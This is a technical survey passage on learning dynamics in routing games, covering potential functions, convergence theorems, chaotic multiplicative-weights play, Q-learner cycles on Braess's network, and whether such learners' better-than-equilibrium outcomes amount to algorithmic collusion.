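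### A routing game with reactions has no potential

When controllers observe the previous round's flows, each choice they make affects the next state, and the game may then have no potential even when costs are linear. Suppose two controllers play two rounds on Pigou's network. Controller 1 sends either 1/4 or 3/8 over the variable link in round 1, and 1/4 in round 2. Controller 2 sends 1/4 in round 1, and in round 2 it can either send 1/4 whatever happened or send 1/3 if controller 1 sent 3/8.

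If controller 1 sends 1/4 in round 1, both plans lead to the same play, so a potential would have to give them the same value. If it sends 3/8, switching from the first plan to the second raises controller 1's cost by 1/48 and lowers controller 2's by 1/72. The potential would then have to be 1/48 higher under the second plan to match controller 1's costs and 1/72 lower to match controller 2's, so no function can be a potential for both.

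Fox and colleagues overlook this problem in their main routing example, where vehicles move link by link through a layered network and each can react to the positions of all the others. Their proposed potential leaves out the effect of a vehicle's moves on the other vehicles' later choices. Suppose vehicle 1's first move determines whether vehicle 2 can later choose between sharing a link with vehicle 1 and sharing an equally fast link with vehicle 3. Vehicle 2's choice does not affect its own travel time but does affect vehicle 1's, which leads to the same contradiction. The potential is correct if each vehicle reacts only to its own position.

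Fox and colleagues' convergence theorem does not cover their routing experiment, but the learners did settle when there were four vehicles. Over ten runs per method, natural policy gradient took about 50 iterations to settle and ordinary policy gradient about 2,000. With five or more vehicles, ordinary policy gradient had not settled after 3,000 iterations. The researchers measured the distance to each run's final policy, which shows that learning stopped but not that it reached an equilibrium.

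Learners can also converge without a potential. With quadratic costs, two or more controllers have no exact potential, but on Pigou's network every set of flows satisfies

Σ_r slope_r · (x_r − x*_r) ≥ (3/4) · X* · Σ_r (x_r − x*_r)²,

where x*_r and X* are the equilibrium flows and slope_r is the slope of controller r's cost. Small enough steps against the slopes therefore bring the controllers closer to equilibrium in every round. This holds for any number of controllers, provided that they do not react to past flows.

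### The theorems and the actor-critic controllers

The controllers in *Fighting for Routes* observed past flows and had a recurrent layer, so their game lacked an exact potential even with linear costs. The controllers also violated other assumptions of the theorems.

The experiment did not discount rewards, so γ = 1. The step size in Leonardos and colleagues' guarantee is proportional to (1 − γ)³, which is zero in that case. Their players also choose from a finite list of actions, while a controller can divide its traffic in infinitely many ways.

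A3C also explores differently from the learners that Leonardos and colleagues analyze. When those learners estimate gradients from samples, they must choose a uniformly random action with probability ε². This keeps every action's probability above a fixed minimum, without which the variance of the estimates could be unbounded. A3C uses an entropy bonus, which doesn't guarantee such a minimum.

The theorems of Ding and colleagues cover function approximation only if each player's action values are a linear function of features fixed in advance. They therefore don't cover neural networks, which learn their own features and which Ding and colleagues leave to future work.

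The theorems are harder to extend to policies with memory. They assume that policies depend on a current state that every player observes, whereas a recurrent layer carries private information from earlier rounds. If the state were defined as the whole history of play, the controllers could react to anything in that history, and the two-round example shows that such reactions rule out a potential function.

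A simpler experiment would satisfy the assumptions. Controllers with linear costs could learn probabilities for a finite list of ways to divide their traffic. They would discount future costs, maintain a minimum level of exploration and choose without information about past rounds. The repeated game would then have one state and an exact potential.

### Vehicles that see only the links they use

A driver usually learns the travel times on the chosen route but not on the others. Game theorists call this semi-bandit feedback when the driver sees a separate time for each link on that route. A learner can still estimate every link's travel time without bias. In each round, its estimate for a link is the observed time divided by its probability of using that link, or zero if it didn't use the link. If it uses a link a tenth of the time and the link takes 3 minutes, its estimates are 30 minutes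 in one round out of ten and 0 in the rest, which average 3. Rarely used links give very noisy estimates, so learners have to explore.

According to Michou and colleagues, Cui and colleagues (2022) showed that individual vehicles with partial feedback can reach an approximate equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the game. That guarantee applies to the best round of the run. Panageas and colleagues (2023) then bounded the average exploitability over T rounds by a term of order T^(−1/5), so halving the bound takes 32 times as many rounds. Their algorithm also has vanishing regret against arbitrary opponents.

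Michou and colleagues want the strategies in the latest round to converge. This is hard because the potential is not convex when vehicles choose links at random. Suppose two vehicles choose between links A and B, and travel time on each equals the number of vehicles there. If their probabilities of taking A are 1/2 + u and 1/2 + v, the potential is 5/2 + 2uv. The vehicles are in equilibrium when both choose by tossing a coin, so that u = v = 0. But if one starts to favour A and the other B, uv becomes negative and the potential falls. Ordinary gradient learners therefore tend to leave this equilibrium and end up on different links.

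The algorithm of Michou and colleagues adds a consensus penalty that grows with the squared distance between each vehicle's link probabilities and the average over all vehicles. In the example, a penalty of strength ρ adds (ρ/2) · (u − v)². When ρ is above 1, the sum of potential and penalty is lowest only at u = v = 0. For linear costs in general, ρ must exceed the steepest slope of any link's cost. Vehicles do not need to communicate, because each can estimate the average probabilities from the number of vehicles on the links it uses.

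From any starting point, the expected squared distance from equilibrium after t rounds is then at most of order t^(−2/3), and the expected exploitability is at most of order t^(−1/3). Halving the exploitability bound therefore takes eight times as many rounds. The amount of exploration also falls as t^(−1/3). Michou and colleagues give an example in which exploration alone is enough to keep exploitability at that order.

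These guarantees require all vehicles to have the same available routes, know how many vehicles there are, observe the loads on their links and use the same algorithm. Travel time on every link must also rise strictly with traffic, which excludes the constant links in Pigou's and Braess's networks. If one vehicle in the example instead always takes A, the other's best reply is B. With ρ = 2, however, the penalty pulls the other vehicle towards the first vehicle's choice until it takes A half the time, so its travel time averages 1.5 instead of 1. Michou and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could drop the penalty once its estimated regret grows too large.

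The penalty can also raise the social cost. In the game with two vehicles and two links, it makes the vehicles converge to an equilibrium in which each chooses a link by coin toss. Their total cost then averages 3, which is 3/2 of the optimum. Ordinary gradient learners would tend to find an equilibrium in which the vehicles take different links, for a total cost of 2.

### What learners reach without a potential

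*Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) describes the long-run behaviour of learners whose policies may never settle, for games with states in general. It calls the possible outcomes Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibria, each of which is a probability distribution over states and the policies in use when those states occur.

A long run of play is in equilibrium if, in every state, no player would gain on average by replacing its next action with a fixed one in a randomly chosen round. The player knows the state but not the policies in use in that round. After the replacement, everyone, including that player, continues with that round's policies. When the game has only one state, this is the ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium, which learners approach when their regret vanishes.

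Learners reach this set if they have vanishing regret in each state, measured with scores that include an action's future effects, and if they accurately estimate those scores for the players' current policies. D'Andrea and Light prove that an actor-critic method meets both conditions if exploration fades slowly enough and random play can lead from any state to any other. If the policies also converge while every state keeps occurring in a positive share of rounds, the limit is a Nash equilibrium from every state.

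The actor-critic learners keep a separate table entry for each state and combination of actions, and they observe what all players did. Extending the result to neural networks remains an open problem. The guaranteed convergence is also slow. For two controllers that observe only the previous round's choices, the bound on how much a controller could gain by replacing its actions shrinks more slowly than T^(−1/12) over T rounds, so halving it takes more than 4,000 times as many rounds. A policy-gradient method that uses only each player's own rewards has a better bound, which takes eight times as many episodes to halve.

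This equilibrium set can include cooperation sustained by threats, which vanishing ordinary regret rules out. The test accounts for the other players' reactions to a replaced action, since their current policies may punish it. For two controllers on the linear Braess network, the threat of a permanent switch from 1/4 to 1/3 passes the test if the discount factor is at least 9/17, so the set contains both the social optimum and the stage equilibrium. D'Andrea and Light also prove that every outcome in the set is the limit of some learning algorithms with the two properties, though a particular algorithm may reach only part of the set.

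Their welfare guarantee extends Roughgarden's smoothness argument to games with states. If the payoffs in each state are smooth with constants λ and κ, the players' average total payoff in that state is at least

[λ · (best total payoff in the state) − loss] / (1 + κ).

The loss is γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of bounds on how much each player alone can change the probabilities of the next state. It is small if each vehicle has little effect on the next state, as may be the case in a large traffic system.

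If controllers observe the exact flows of the previous round, however, any one of them can change the next state with certainty. With γ = 0.9, the loss is then at least 9 per controller. D'Andrea and Light scale payoffs between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is vacuous unless λ is above 9.

Even a useful payoff guarantee does not necessarily limit the price of anarchy, because payoffs depend on the travel time they are measured against. Suppose a controller's payoff on Pigou's linear network is the time it saves compared with the constant link. As the number of controllers grows, the total payoff at equilibrium approaches zero, even though their travel time remains at most 4/3 of the optimum.

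## Fixed learning rates, cycles and chaos

The convergence theorems for gradient learners and for exponential weighting require small steps. If learners keep a large fixed step, they can overshoot the equilibrium every day, and their average travel time can rise above the price-of-anarchy bound.

### Overshooting on two identical links

Multiplicative weights is another name for exponential weighting, in which a learner multiplies each route's weight by e^(−η · travel time) after every round. Suppose very many tiny drivers use this rule on two parallel links, A and B. They all start with the same probabilities and see both travel times after each round. If the total traffic is D and a share x of it takes link A, the travel times are (Dx)^p and (D(1 − x))^p. The odds of taking link A, x/(1 − x), then change as follows:

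new odds = old odds × e^(−a · [x^p − (1 − x)^p]), where a = η · D^p.

The effective step a is the learning rate multiplied by the travel time on a link that carries all the traffic.

Equilibrium is at x = 1/2. This is also the social optimum, so the price of anarchy of this network is exactly 1. Suppose the share is slightly off, at 1/2 + u. The logarithm of the odds is then about 4u, and the term in square brackets is about 4pu/2^p. One update therefore multiplies the deviation u by

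1 − a · p/2^p.

The deviation shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires a < 2^(p+1)/p. With linear costs, the limit is 4. When a is between 2 and 4, drivers overshoot every day, but by less each time.

The effective step a grows with demand because drivers respond to absolute differences in travel time. Suppose η is 0.1 per minute, costs are linear, and a link carrying all the traffic would take 30 minutes. Then a = 3 and play converges. If the traffic doubles, a = 6 and play no longer converges, even though the drivers learn as before. If costs grow with the fourth power of traffic (p = 4), doubling the traffic multiplies a by 16.

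With linear costs, a = 8 and a starting share of 0.6, the odds fall from 1.5 to 1.5 · e^(−1.6), or about 0.30, so the next day's share is 0.23. The shares after that are 0.96, 0.015, 0.97 and 0.018, and play settles into a two-day cycle between about 0.02 and 0.98. Nearly everyone takes one link one day and the other link the next, and the social cost is 1.92 times the optimum. At a = 4.4, which is much closer to the limit, the social cost of the cycle is still about 25% above the optimum.

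### Two vehicles

Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, proved that two vehicles can cycle in the same way. Each vehicle picks one of two identical links at random and updates its probabilities from expected travel times, scaled so that the longest possible time is 1. When both vehicles start with the same probabilities and η = 10, the effective step is 5. From almost every such start, the vehicles end up switching together each day between the two links, each choosing that day's favoured link with a probability of about 0.86. In a second example, where one link takes 1.4 times as long as the other at the same load and η = 40, play can be chaotic.

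The cycle on identical links depends on both vehicles starting with the same probabilities. Suppose one vehicle takes link A with probability x and the other with a smaller probability y. Each update multiplies the ratio of their odds of taking A by e^(10(x − y)), which is more than 1, so the ratio keeps growing. Their combined preference for A stays within fixed limits, so one vehicle ends up always on link A and the other always on link B, at the lowest possible cost.

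### Average flow and average cost

Very many tiny drivers who all share the same probabilities cannot settle through such a separation. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) analysed this case in *The route to chaos in routing games*, for two links whose travel times are proportional to their traffic, with possibly different slopes. The equilibrium, which is again the social optimum, puts a share b of the traffic on link A. Let a be η times the total traffic times the average slope of the two links. The equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 1/(b(1 − b)), which is 4 for an even split and about 4.8 for a 70–30 split.

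Even when play never settles, the average share on link A converges exactly to b. After T rounds, the logarithm of the odds equals its starting value minus

2a · Σ_t (x_t − b).

The odds stay within fixed limits because drivers return to a link once it is nearly empty. The sum of the deviations is therefore bounded too, so when it is divided by T, the average deviation goes to zero as T grows.

The average cost behaves differently because a crowded day loses more time than a quiet day saves. Chotibut and colleagues show that

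average social cost ÷ optimum = 1 + (variance of x) / (b(1 − b)).

A share that varies between 0 and 1 with mean b has a variance of at most b(1 − b), so the maximum ratio is 2. In the run with a = 8, the average share is 1/2, the variance is 0.229 and the ratio is 1.92, well above 4/3, the limit for linear costs at equilibrium.

This outcome is consistent with the regret theorems because these drivers have high regret. Their trips take 0.96D on average, while a driver who always took the same link would have averaged D/2.

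### What chaos means here

When the two links differ, a large enough effective step leads to Li–Yorke chaos. Play then has cycles of every length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close to each other infinitely often but always move apart again.

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof of chaos. Suppose b = 0.3 and play starts at a share of 0.2. If a is large enough, nearly everyone takes link A the next day, so the shares over the first three days add up to more than 3b = 0.9. By the formula for the odds, the share on the fourth day must then be below 0.2. Because the share rises after one day but is below its starting value after three, some starting share must produce a three-day cycle, which implies chaos.

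Chaos in this sense is compatible with orderly traffic from most starting points. An uncountable set can be so small that a random start has zero probability of landing in it, and almost all other starts may lead to a stable cycle. In simulations with b = 0.7, however, Chotibut and colleagues found that as they raised demand, play went from equilibrium to a two-day cycle, then a four-day cycle, and then movement that looked erratic. They proved that the number of distinguishable traffic histories grows exponentially with the number of days, even if an observer records only whether each day was near equilibrium or which link was overused.

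### Other learning rules and mixed populations

Multiplicative weights is one of the follow-the-regularised-leader algorithms, which choose probabilities that minimise the sum of a penalty on extreme probabilities and η times the total past cost. Bielawski and colleagues (2021) prove that chaos appears for a broad class of penalties when demand is high and the links differ.

For one penalty and b = 0.61, they found that the equilibrium attracts nearby starting points, while other starting points lead to cycles or chaos. An experimenter who nudged play away from that equilibrium and watched it return would wrongly conclude that learning always converges. Multiplicative weights avoids this problem on two linear links, where a locally stable equilibrium attracts every starting point that uses both links.

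These results assume that all drivers learn at the same speed from the same starting probabilities. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, drop both assumptions. They prove that play converges if every group learns slowly enough, and that it is chaotic if every group learns fast enough and the links differ. The average share over the whole population still converges to b, although a single group's average may not. In one of their simulations, play among 999 types with different learning rates and starting probabilities was still erratic after 20,000 rounds. Average social cost was higher than at equilibrium whenever play did not settle, but it was sometimes lower under chaotic play than in a regular cycle.

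The model is inspired by the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if fewer than about 60% of the population goes. In the original simulations, attendance never settled but averaged close to the equilibrium level.

A mixture of fast and slow learners can be stable even if the fast ones alone would not be. Near an even split on two identical linear links, the population behaves like a single group whose effective step is the average over all drivers. If 40% of drivers have an effective step of 8 and the rest hardly adapt, the average is about 3.2, below the stability limit of 4.

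### Steeper costs

The harm from overshooting grows quickly as travel time rises more steeply with traffic. Piliouras and colleagues prove (Theorem 12) that on two identical links with travel time x^p, where x is the link's share of traffic, almost every start leads to the same two-day cycle once a exceeds 2^(p+1)/p. Play repeats after two days only if the two days' differences in travel time between the links cancel. This difference increases with the first link's share, so the second day's split must mirror the first. As a grows, the cycle approaches one in which all the traffic switches links every day, and the average travel time tends to 2^p times the optimum.

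| p | Limit on a for stability | Average cost at twice that limit | Average cost as a grows without limit | Worst price of anarchy over all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.92 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.75 | 4 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 7.83 | 8 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 8 | 15.97 | 16 | 2.15 |

Costs in the table are multiples of the optimum. The last column applies to tiny drivers and polynomial costs of degree at most p with no negative coefficients. The orbit in the theorem by Piliouras and colleagues is a regular two-day cycle, although they call it "chaotic", and a driver who noticed the pattern could avoid the crowd every day.

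They also construct an example in which gradient learners behave chaotically. Link B always takes 2/3. Link A takes 2x/3 when its share of drivers, x, is at most 0.7, and above that its travel time rises with a slope of 5. Each day, x changes by η times the amount by which link B's travel time exceeds link A's. With η = 1, a share of 0.1 becomes 0.7, then 0.9, then 0.1 again, and this three-day cycle implies chaos. Over the cycle, both links take 2/3 on average, as they do at equilibrium. But because link A's travel time is not linear in x, the average share is about 0.57 instead of the equilibrium 0.74. The average social cost is 0.84, compared with 0.67 at equilibrium and 0.5 at the optimum. With η below 0.4, shares that start near the equilibrium would converge to it.

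### Whether learners would keep their steps small

Convergence theorems rule out these cycles by limiting the step. *Routing in an Uncertain World* (2022) proves that the average flow under exponential weighting approaches equilibrium at a known rate if the step suits the planned number of rounds. The step can also shrink in proportion to 1/√t, which slows the guaranteed convergence by a logarithmic factor. On two identical linear links, an effective step that shrinks this way reaches the stability limit after four rounds if it starts at 8, and after 10,000 rounds if it starts at 400.

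Piliouras and colleagues argue that real learners would not choose their steps so carefully, because independent learners would have to know the total demand and how steeply costs rise. They admit that a = 2^p/p would give very fast convergence but consider it too fragile to rely on. However, learners do not need this exact value, because they also converge with any step size below twice this value.

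Chotibut and colleagues add that demand may keep growing. If it grows in proportion to √t, it cancels a learning rate that shrinks as 1/√t, and play with linear costs can stay chaotic forever. They also cite simulations in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks and failed to settle. But according to the passage they quote from that research, the cause was slow stabilisation, which smaller learning rates would probably make worse. Bielawski and colleagues (2021) cite more relevant evidence from experiments with people, which estimated much higher learning rates than the usual regret guarantees allow.

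The standard reply is to measure travel time as a fraction of the worst possible travel time, which makes the effective step η at any level of traffic. Chotibut and colleagues object that this only hides slow convergence, because the regret bound is then in units of the worst possible travel time. They are right about the general bound, but on two identical linear links a step of a = 1 halves the distance from equilibrium every round, whatever the demand. Their objection is stronger when travel time rises steeply with traffic. With p = 10 and a = 1, halving the distance takes about 70 rounds. For m routes, Piliouras and colleagues estimate that a useful regret guarantee can require on the order of m^(2p) rounds.

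Some learning rules limit the step automatically. Palaiopanos and colleagues studied a variant that multiplies each route's probability by 1 − ε · (travel time) before rescaling. They proved that if the rule's resting points are isolated, it converges to a Nash equilibrium in every congestion game with finitely many vehicles, from any start that gives every route some probability. The fixed rate ε only has to keep the factor positive at all times, so a learner must know the longest possible travel time to choose it. For tiny drivers on two identical linear links, keeping the factor positive also keeps the effective step near equilibrium below 2.

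Drivers could avoid even that by comparing delays with their own usual travel time. If they divide every travel time by its equilibrium value, total demand cancels out, and the equilibrium on two identical links is stable for η below 2/p. With linear costs (p = 1), the equilibrium stays stable if drivers cut their odds of taking a link by up to 18% when it is 10% slower than the other. With p = 4, the limit is about 5%. Drivers could easily react more strongly than that, but they would also have to react on the same day to destabilize the equilibrium. If only a tenth of them reconsider their route each day, each can react roughly ten times as strongly before the equilibrium becomes unstable. The papers on chaos do not measure how strongly real drivers react or how many reconsider their route each day, so they show that instability is possible but not how common it is.

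### The effective step of a deep learner

A deep learner's stated learning rate cannot be compared directly with these limits because it scales changes in a neural network's weights. The resulting change in route shares also depends on the network, the size of the rewards, the batch and the optimisation method. The same mechanism could still operate, for example in A3C, where longer travel times produce larger advantages and therefore larger updates unless the software rescales them.

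None of the papers on chaos trains a neural network, and Roman and Turrini do not report how far their controllers' flows moved between updates. The closest evidence is from Leonardos and colleagues, whose simpler policy-gradient learners no longer converged consistently when the step rose from 0.0001 to 0.001. Researchers could measure the effective step directly by recording the route shares before and after each update and comparing the change with the difference in travel times.

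The learned costs in *Fighting for Routes* give only a rough indication of how much the flows varied. With two controllers and linear links, if the total flow on each variable link swung between 1/2 and 5/6, around its equilibrium value of 2/3, the cost would be 161.1 instead of 155.6. A close match with the prediction is therefore evidence against swings of that size around equilibrium. But, as with exploration, equally large variation around the social optimum would match the prediction exactly.

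## One hundred Q-learners on Braess's network

*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) studies populations of 100 simple Q-learners on Braess's network. Many of these populations kept cycling, and their average travel time was then below its equilibrium value. Equilibrium on this network gives the highest possible average travel time, so cycling can only lower it. Cycling could only raise travel time on the two identical links, because equilibrium there is the social optimum.

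### Three routes and three estimates

Let u and d be the shares of drivers on the two outer routes, "up" and "down", and m the share on the middle route, which uses both variable links. The travel times are

up = 1 + u + m = 2 − d
down = 1 + d + m = 2 − u
middle = 1 + m = 2 − u − d.

Averaging over all drivers gives

average travel time = 1.5 + [m² + (u − d)²]/2.

The drivers' average travel time is lowest, at 1.5, when they split evenly between the outer routes. It is highest when they all take the middle route, where it reaches the equilibrium value of 2.

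A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After taking an action, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The drivers of Carissimo and colleagues observe no state and give no weight to later rounds, so after each trip they simply move the estimate for that route a fraction α of the way towards the new travel time. Each driver stores only three numbers. It takes the route with the lowest estimate in 99% of rounds and picks one of the three at random in the other 1%, a scheme known as ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.01.

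Carissimo and colleagues ran every setting 40 times, with 100,000 rounds in each run. They argued that drivers on a changing network must keep learning, so they kept exploration constant, whereas many pricing experiments let it fade to zero. The starting estimates were either random numbers between 1 and 2, or 2.1 for the outer routes and 2 for the middle one. The second option puts every driver at equilibrium in the first round.

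### A weak equilibrium

The middle route is faster than an outer route by the share of drivers on that outer route. At equilibrium, drivers take an outer route only when they explore, and each driver explores a given outer route with probability 0.01/3. The middle route is therefore faster by about 0.003 on average, on a trip that takes almost 2. In about half of all rounds, nobody explores an outer route, and all three routes take 2.

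Carissimo and colleagues describe the equilibrium as unique, but with 100 separate drivers there are also equilibria with a single driver on one outer route or on each of them, because a driver who is alone on an outer route gains nothing by leaving it. These equilibria hardly change the average travel time, which is between 1.98 and 2 in all of them.

Random exploration makes the travel time on the middle route vary with a standard deviation of about 0.008. A fast learner with α = 0.6 has an estimate of this time that varies by about 0.005, which is more than the middle route's advantage, so it often ranks the routes wrongly. For a slow learner with α = 0.01, the estimate varies by about 0.0006, which is small enough to tell that the middle route is better.

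### How the cycle works

Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to delay. A driver updates only the estimate for the route it has just taken, so its estimates for the other two routes become outdated. For α = 0.6, the travel-time formulas suggest the following sequence.

1. Near equilibrium, almost all drivers take the middle route and record the same travel time, so their estimates of it rise together towards 2. Their estimates for the outer routes date from earlier trips, often when those routes were faster.
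2. Within a few rounds, the middle estimate passes the outdated outer estimates of many drivers, who leave together. A driver who left alone would find a travel time of about 2 and soon return. But if 30 drivers move to each outer route, those routes take only 1.7, because each gets faster as more drivers use the other. The average travel time drops from 2 to 1.58.
3. The middle route now takes only 1.4. The drivers who left do not notice, because their estimate for it is still close to 2.
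4. Exploration sends each of them back to the middle route about once in 300 rounds. One such trip lowers the estimate from 2 to 2 − 0.6 · 0.6 = 1.64. This is below 1.7, so the driver stays.
5. Drivers return one by one, and each adds 0.01 to the travel time on the middle route. The average climbs slowly back towards 2.

Economists call a similar pattern in pricing an Edgeworth cycle, in which firms undercut each other in small steps until one suddenly raises its price.

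In step 4, a single trip is enough only if α is above 1/2, because the outer routes' travel time is halfway between the middle route's travel time and the old estimate of 2. With α = 0.01 and unchanged traffic, a driver would need 69 such trips, which would take about 20,000 rounds. This fits the runs that Carissimo and colleagues plot, where the cycles are short with α = 0.7, with sharp drops and steady climbs, and long with α = 0.01, with some flat stretches near equilibrium.

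### How much time the cycles save

Travel time averaged over whole runs was lowest for learning rates between about 0.6 and 0.8, with both sets of starting values. Carissimo and colleagues plot these averages but do not give their values. Because the best range depends on the other settings, they claim only that faster learning tends to reduce travel time.

The runs that began at equilibrium are the stronger evidence, since favourable starting estimates cannot explain their gains, but they are less informative about the slowest learners. With α = 0.01, exploration alone takes nearly the whole run to lower the outer estimates from 2.1 to about 2, so the starting values keep these drivers at equilibrium.

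Exploration accounts for very little of the saving. If all drivers took the middle route except when exploring, the average would be 1.993, so any larger reduction must come from what the drivers have learned. The next table shows the effect of different shares of drivers taking the middle route when the rest split evenly between the outer routes.

| Share on middle route | Outer routes take | Middle route takes | Average | Saved by always taking the middle route |
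|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 1.9 | 1.905 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.625 | 0.125 |
| 1/3 | 1.667 | 1.333 | 1.556 | 0.222 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Drivers who chose at random in every round would put a third of the traffic on each route and average about 1.56. That is better than equilibrium, so a low average does not show that learners have discovered how to cooperate.

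The last column, (1 − m)²/2, is the average driver's regret for the round. Low regret would force m towards 1 and the travel time towards 2, so these Q-learners have shorter travel times than at equilibrium only because their regret is substantial. An average travel time of 1.75 over a run, for example, would mean that the average driver could have saved at least 0.04 per trip by always taking the middle route.

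### Learning from routes not taken

Carissimo and colleagues also let drivers learn the travel times of the two routes they had not taken, at a separate rate β. As β rose, the average travel time rose too, and when β equalled α the cycles disappeared.

The update rule shows why. If a driver updates all three estimates at the same rate, the gap between its estimates for "up" and for the middle route follows

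new gap = (1 − α) · old gap + α · u.

Since u is never negative, the gap becomes positive once the starting values have faded and someone has explored the route. The driver then prefers the middle route in every round, and traffic stays at equilibrium except for exploration. With β = 0, this argument fails because the two estimates come from different times.

Any single driver was always better off using the extra information, but Carissimo and colleagues conclude that a traffic authority might do better to withhold or delay it.

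### More exploration, less cooperation

The 1% exploration rate comes from an earlier experiment by Cesare Carissimo, *Counter-intuitive Effects of Q-learning Exploration in a Congestion Dilemma* (2024), which also used 100 drivers on Braess's network. Carissimo and colleagues report that small constant exploration rates produced cycles and lower travel times, and that 1% gave the most coordinated behaviour.

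A little more exploration usually improves a single learner's estimates in a fixed environment. It does here too, but drivers with better estimates take the middle route. At 10% exploration, the middle route's advantage at equilibrium is 0.033, ten times as large as at 1%, while the random variation in the estimates is only about three times as large. A fast learner can therefore tell much more easily that the middle route is quicker at equilibrium. The extra random trips save some time directly, but the average travel time would still be 1.94 if drivers otherwise kept to the middle route.

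The effect of exploration may depend on the network. Levy, Klein and Ben-Elia (2018) studied two parallel roads. In their study, traffic settled at the inefficient equilibrium when exploration was small enough, according to *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026).

### The game between designers

In the experiments so far, all 100 drivers had the same settings. Carissimo and colleagues then asked whether competing designers would choose those settings. In their game, each designer picks one driver's learning rate to minimise that driver's average travel time over the whole run.

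They found no symmetric equilibrium, meaning no learning rate that is a best reply when everyone else uses it too. If all others use 0.6, which is close to the best rate for the group, the best reply is about 0.01. If all others use less than 0.05, a high rate such as 0.5 does better. Similarly, a learner does better by exploring more when the others explore little, and by exploring less when they explore a lot.

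Carissimo and colleagues attribute the slow-learning driver's success to averaging out the noise that fast learners create. The table above suggests that its better estimates help it stay on the middle route. That route is never slower than an outer one, so a driver does best by always taking it, apart from any small effect on what the others learn. A driver with α = 0.01 averages over roughly its last 100 trips, so a few slow ones are unlikely to make it switch.

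A designer free to write any program could skip Q-learning and send the car along the middle route every day, which is the dominant choice. If all designers did this, travel time would be 2. Designers who can choose only a learning rate don't have this option, which may be why the restricted game has no symmetric equilibrium.

Two parts of the analysis are less secure. Carissimo and colleagues compare a deviating driver's travel time with the average driver's in the same run, but a test for equilibrium should compare it with the same driver's travel time before deviating. One driver in 100 probably changes the average little, but a cycle that depends on many drivers moving together could be sensitive to small changes. They also state that equilibria between designers would combine different learning rates and achieve little or no saving. Their evidence is the best replies to populations with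 one common rate and a test with rates drawn at random around 0.5. They do not report the travel time of an equilibrium mixture.

### Two groups with different learning rates

Michailidis and colleagues simulated 200 Q-learners travelling to the same destination on a Braess-type network, 100 from each of two starting points. The total travel time is 400 at equilibrium and 300 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3. The formulas in their text, however, give an optimum of 350. The stated values fit the network drawn in their shorter conference version, which has three variable links instead of four.

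The researchers used 40 seeds, with 10,000 rounds per run and exponentially decaying exploration, and tested common learning rates from 0.1 to 1.0. With equal rates, the total ended between 300 and 400, and neither group had a lasting advantage.

Play settled here, but this is not a game-theoretic equilibrium, because a driver on an outer route could save time by switching to the middle one. Once exploration has faded, a driver with an outdated estimate for the middle route never tries it again and so never discovers the saving. Constant exploration, as in the 2025 experiment, would eventually reveal the faster route.

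Michailidis and colleagues then kept the average learning rate at 0.2 and varied the ratio of the two groups' rates from 5:1 to 1:5. At 5:1, one group learns at about 0.33 and the other at 0.07. The faster group had shorter travel times throughout training and afterwards, while total travel time was similar to when the rates were equal.

This seems to conflict with the designers' game, in which a slow driver did best against fast ones. The two experiments differ in several ways, including whether exploration fades and whether one driver or half the population learns at a different rate. Neither experiment tested which difference matters, so it is unclear when fast learning is an advantage.

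The same researchers also modelled part of the Amsterdam metro, where equilibrium and optimum coincide. With equal learning rates, total travel time converged to the optimum. But when they added a hypothetical new line, some unequal learning rates left it permanently above the optimum. Failing to reach equilibrium can only add travel time on the metro network, whereas it saves time on Braess's network because equilibrium there is so much slower than the optimum.

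### Whether this is collusion

Carissimo and colleagues use "collusion" for any outcome that gives the players more than the stage-game equilibrium. Economists often also require a punishment scheme, which *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) defines as a rule that responds to departures from a prescribed path and makes them unprofitable.

The drivers on Braess's network have no such rule. They keep no record of what anyone did, so they cannot recognise a deviation, and a driver who always took the middle route would gain. They save time because errors in their estimates happen to benefit everyone. "Better than equilibrium" describes this outcome without implying that the drivers reached it by strategy.

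In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza analysed this kind of error in a simpler game. Two players each have two dollars and can put them into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before they split it equally. Each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does. Yet when g was large, Q-learners without memory cooperated most of the time, in irregular cycles, in simulations with 10% exploration and a learning rate of 0.05.

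Both players' payoffs depend on the same joint choices, so their errors are correlated and they tend to switch together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. For two players with identical starting estimates, they prove in a continuous-time approximation that lasting cooperation requires an exploration rate below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The limit is about 67% for g = 1.8 and 18% for g = 1.2. Even below the limit, some starting estimates lead to constant defection. The theorem does not cover 100 drivers with three routes, but the mechanism resembles the first two steps of the routing cycle.

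Memory does not necessarily turn such outcomes into collusion in the stricter sense. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners that set prices and remembered both sellers' last prices. On average, prices ended about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the rival cut its own in 1,013 pairs, which looks like punishment, but the rival also cut its price after a forced increase in 960 pairs.

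They then froze each seller's policy and calculated the other's best response exactly. The best deviation raised profit by 17.5% on average, so the apparent punishment did not make deviating unprofitable. The learners had never found the profitable deviation. When the researchers paired sellers from different training runs, the gap between the actual and the competitive price shrank by 80%.

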